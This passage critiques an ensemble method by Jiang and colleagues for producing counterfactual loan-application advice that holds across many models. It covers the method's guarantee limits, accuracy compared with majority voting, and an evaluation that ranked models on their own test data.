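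This guarantee does not cover models outside the chosen group. A group of two models out of 30 would satisfy it, even if the other 28 rejected an applicant who followed the advice. The tests did not measure how often a newly trained model would accept such an applicant, which anyone planning to reapply needs to know. They also did not measure the size of the recommended changes, so they can't show how much more effort the extra reliability requires.

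The method's decision can differ from the majority's. In one worked example, three of five models reject a loan application, but the method approves it because those three models disagree about one another's counterfactuals. Whether someone gets a loan can therefore depend on how consistent the models' counterfactuals are with one another, which has little to do with whether that person will repay.

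Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise accuracy. With sets of 30 models and no preferences, its accuracy was within one percentage point of majority voting on two data sets, but on credit risk it was 68.2%, compared with 70.9% for majority voting. Preferring more accurate models raised the method's accuracy on credit risk to 71.0%, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers ranked the models by their accuracy on the same test cases they used to evaluate the method.

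A lender could also promise to approve any applicant who reaches the recommended debt ratio within, say, a year, as long as nothing else in the application has got worse. The lender would not have to find a change that works for many models, and the applicant would need to reduce the ratio by only 5 points. The lender would bear the risk that a retrained model would reject the applicant.
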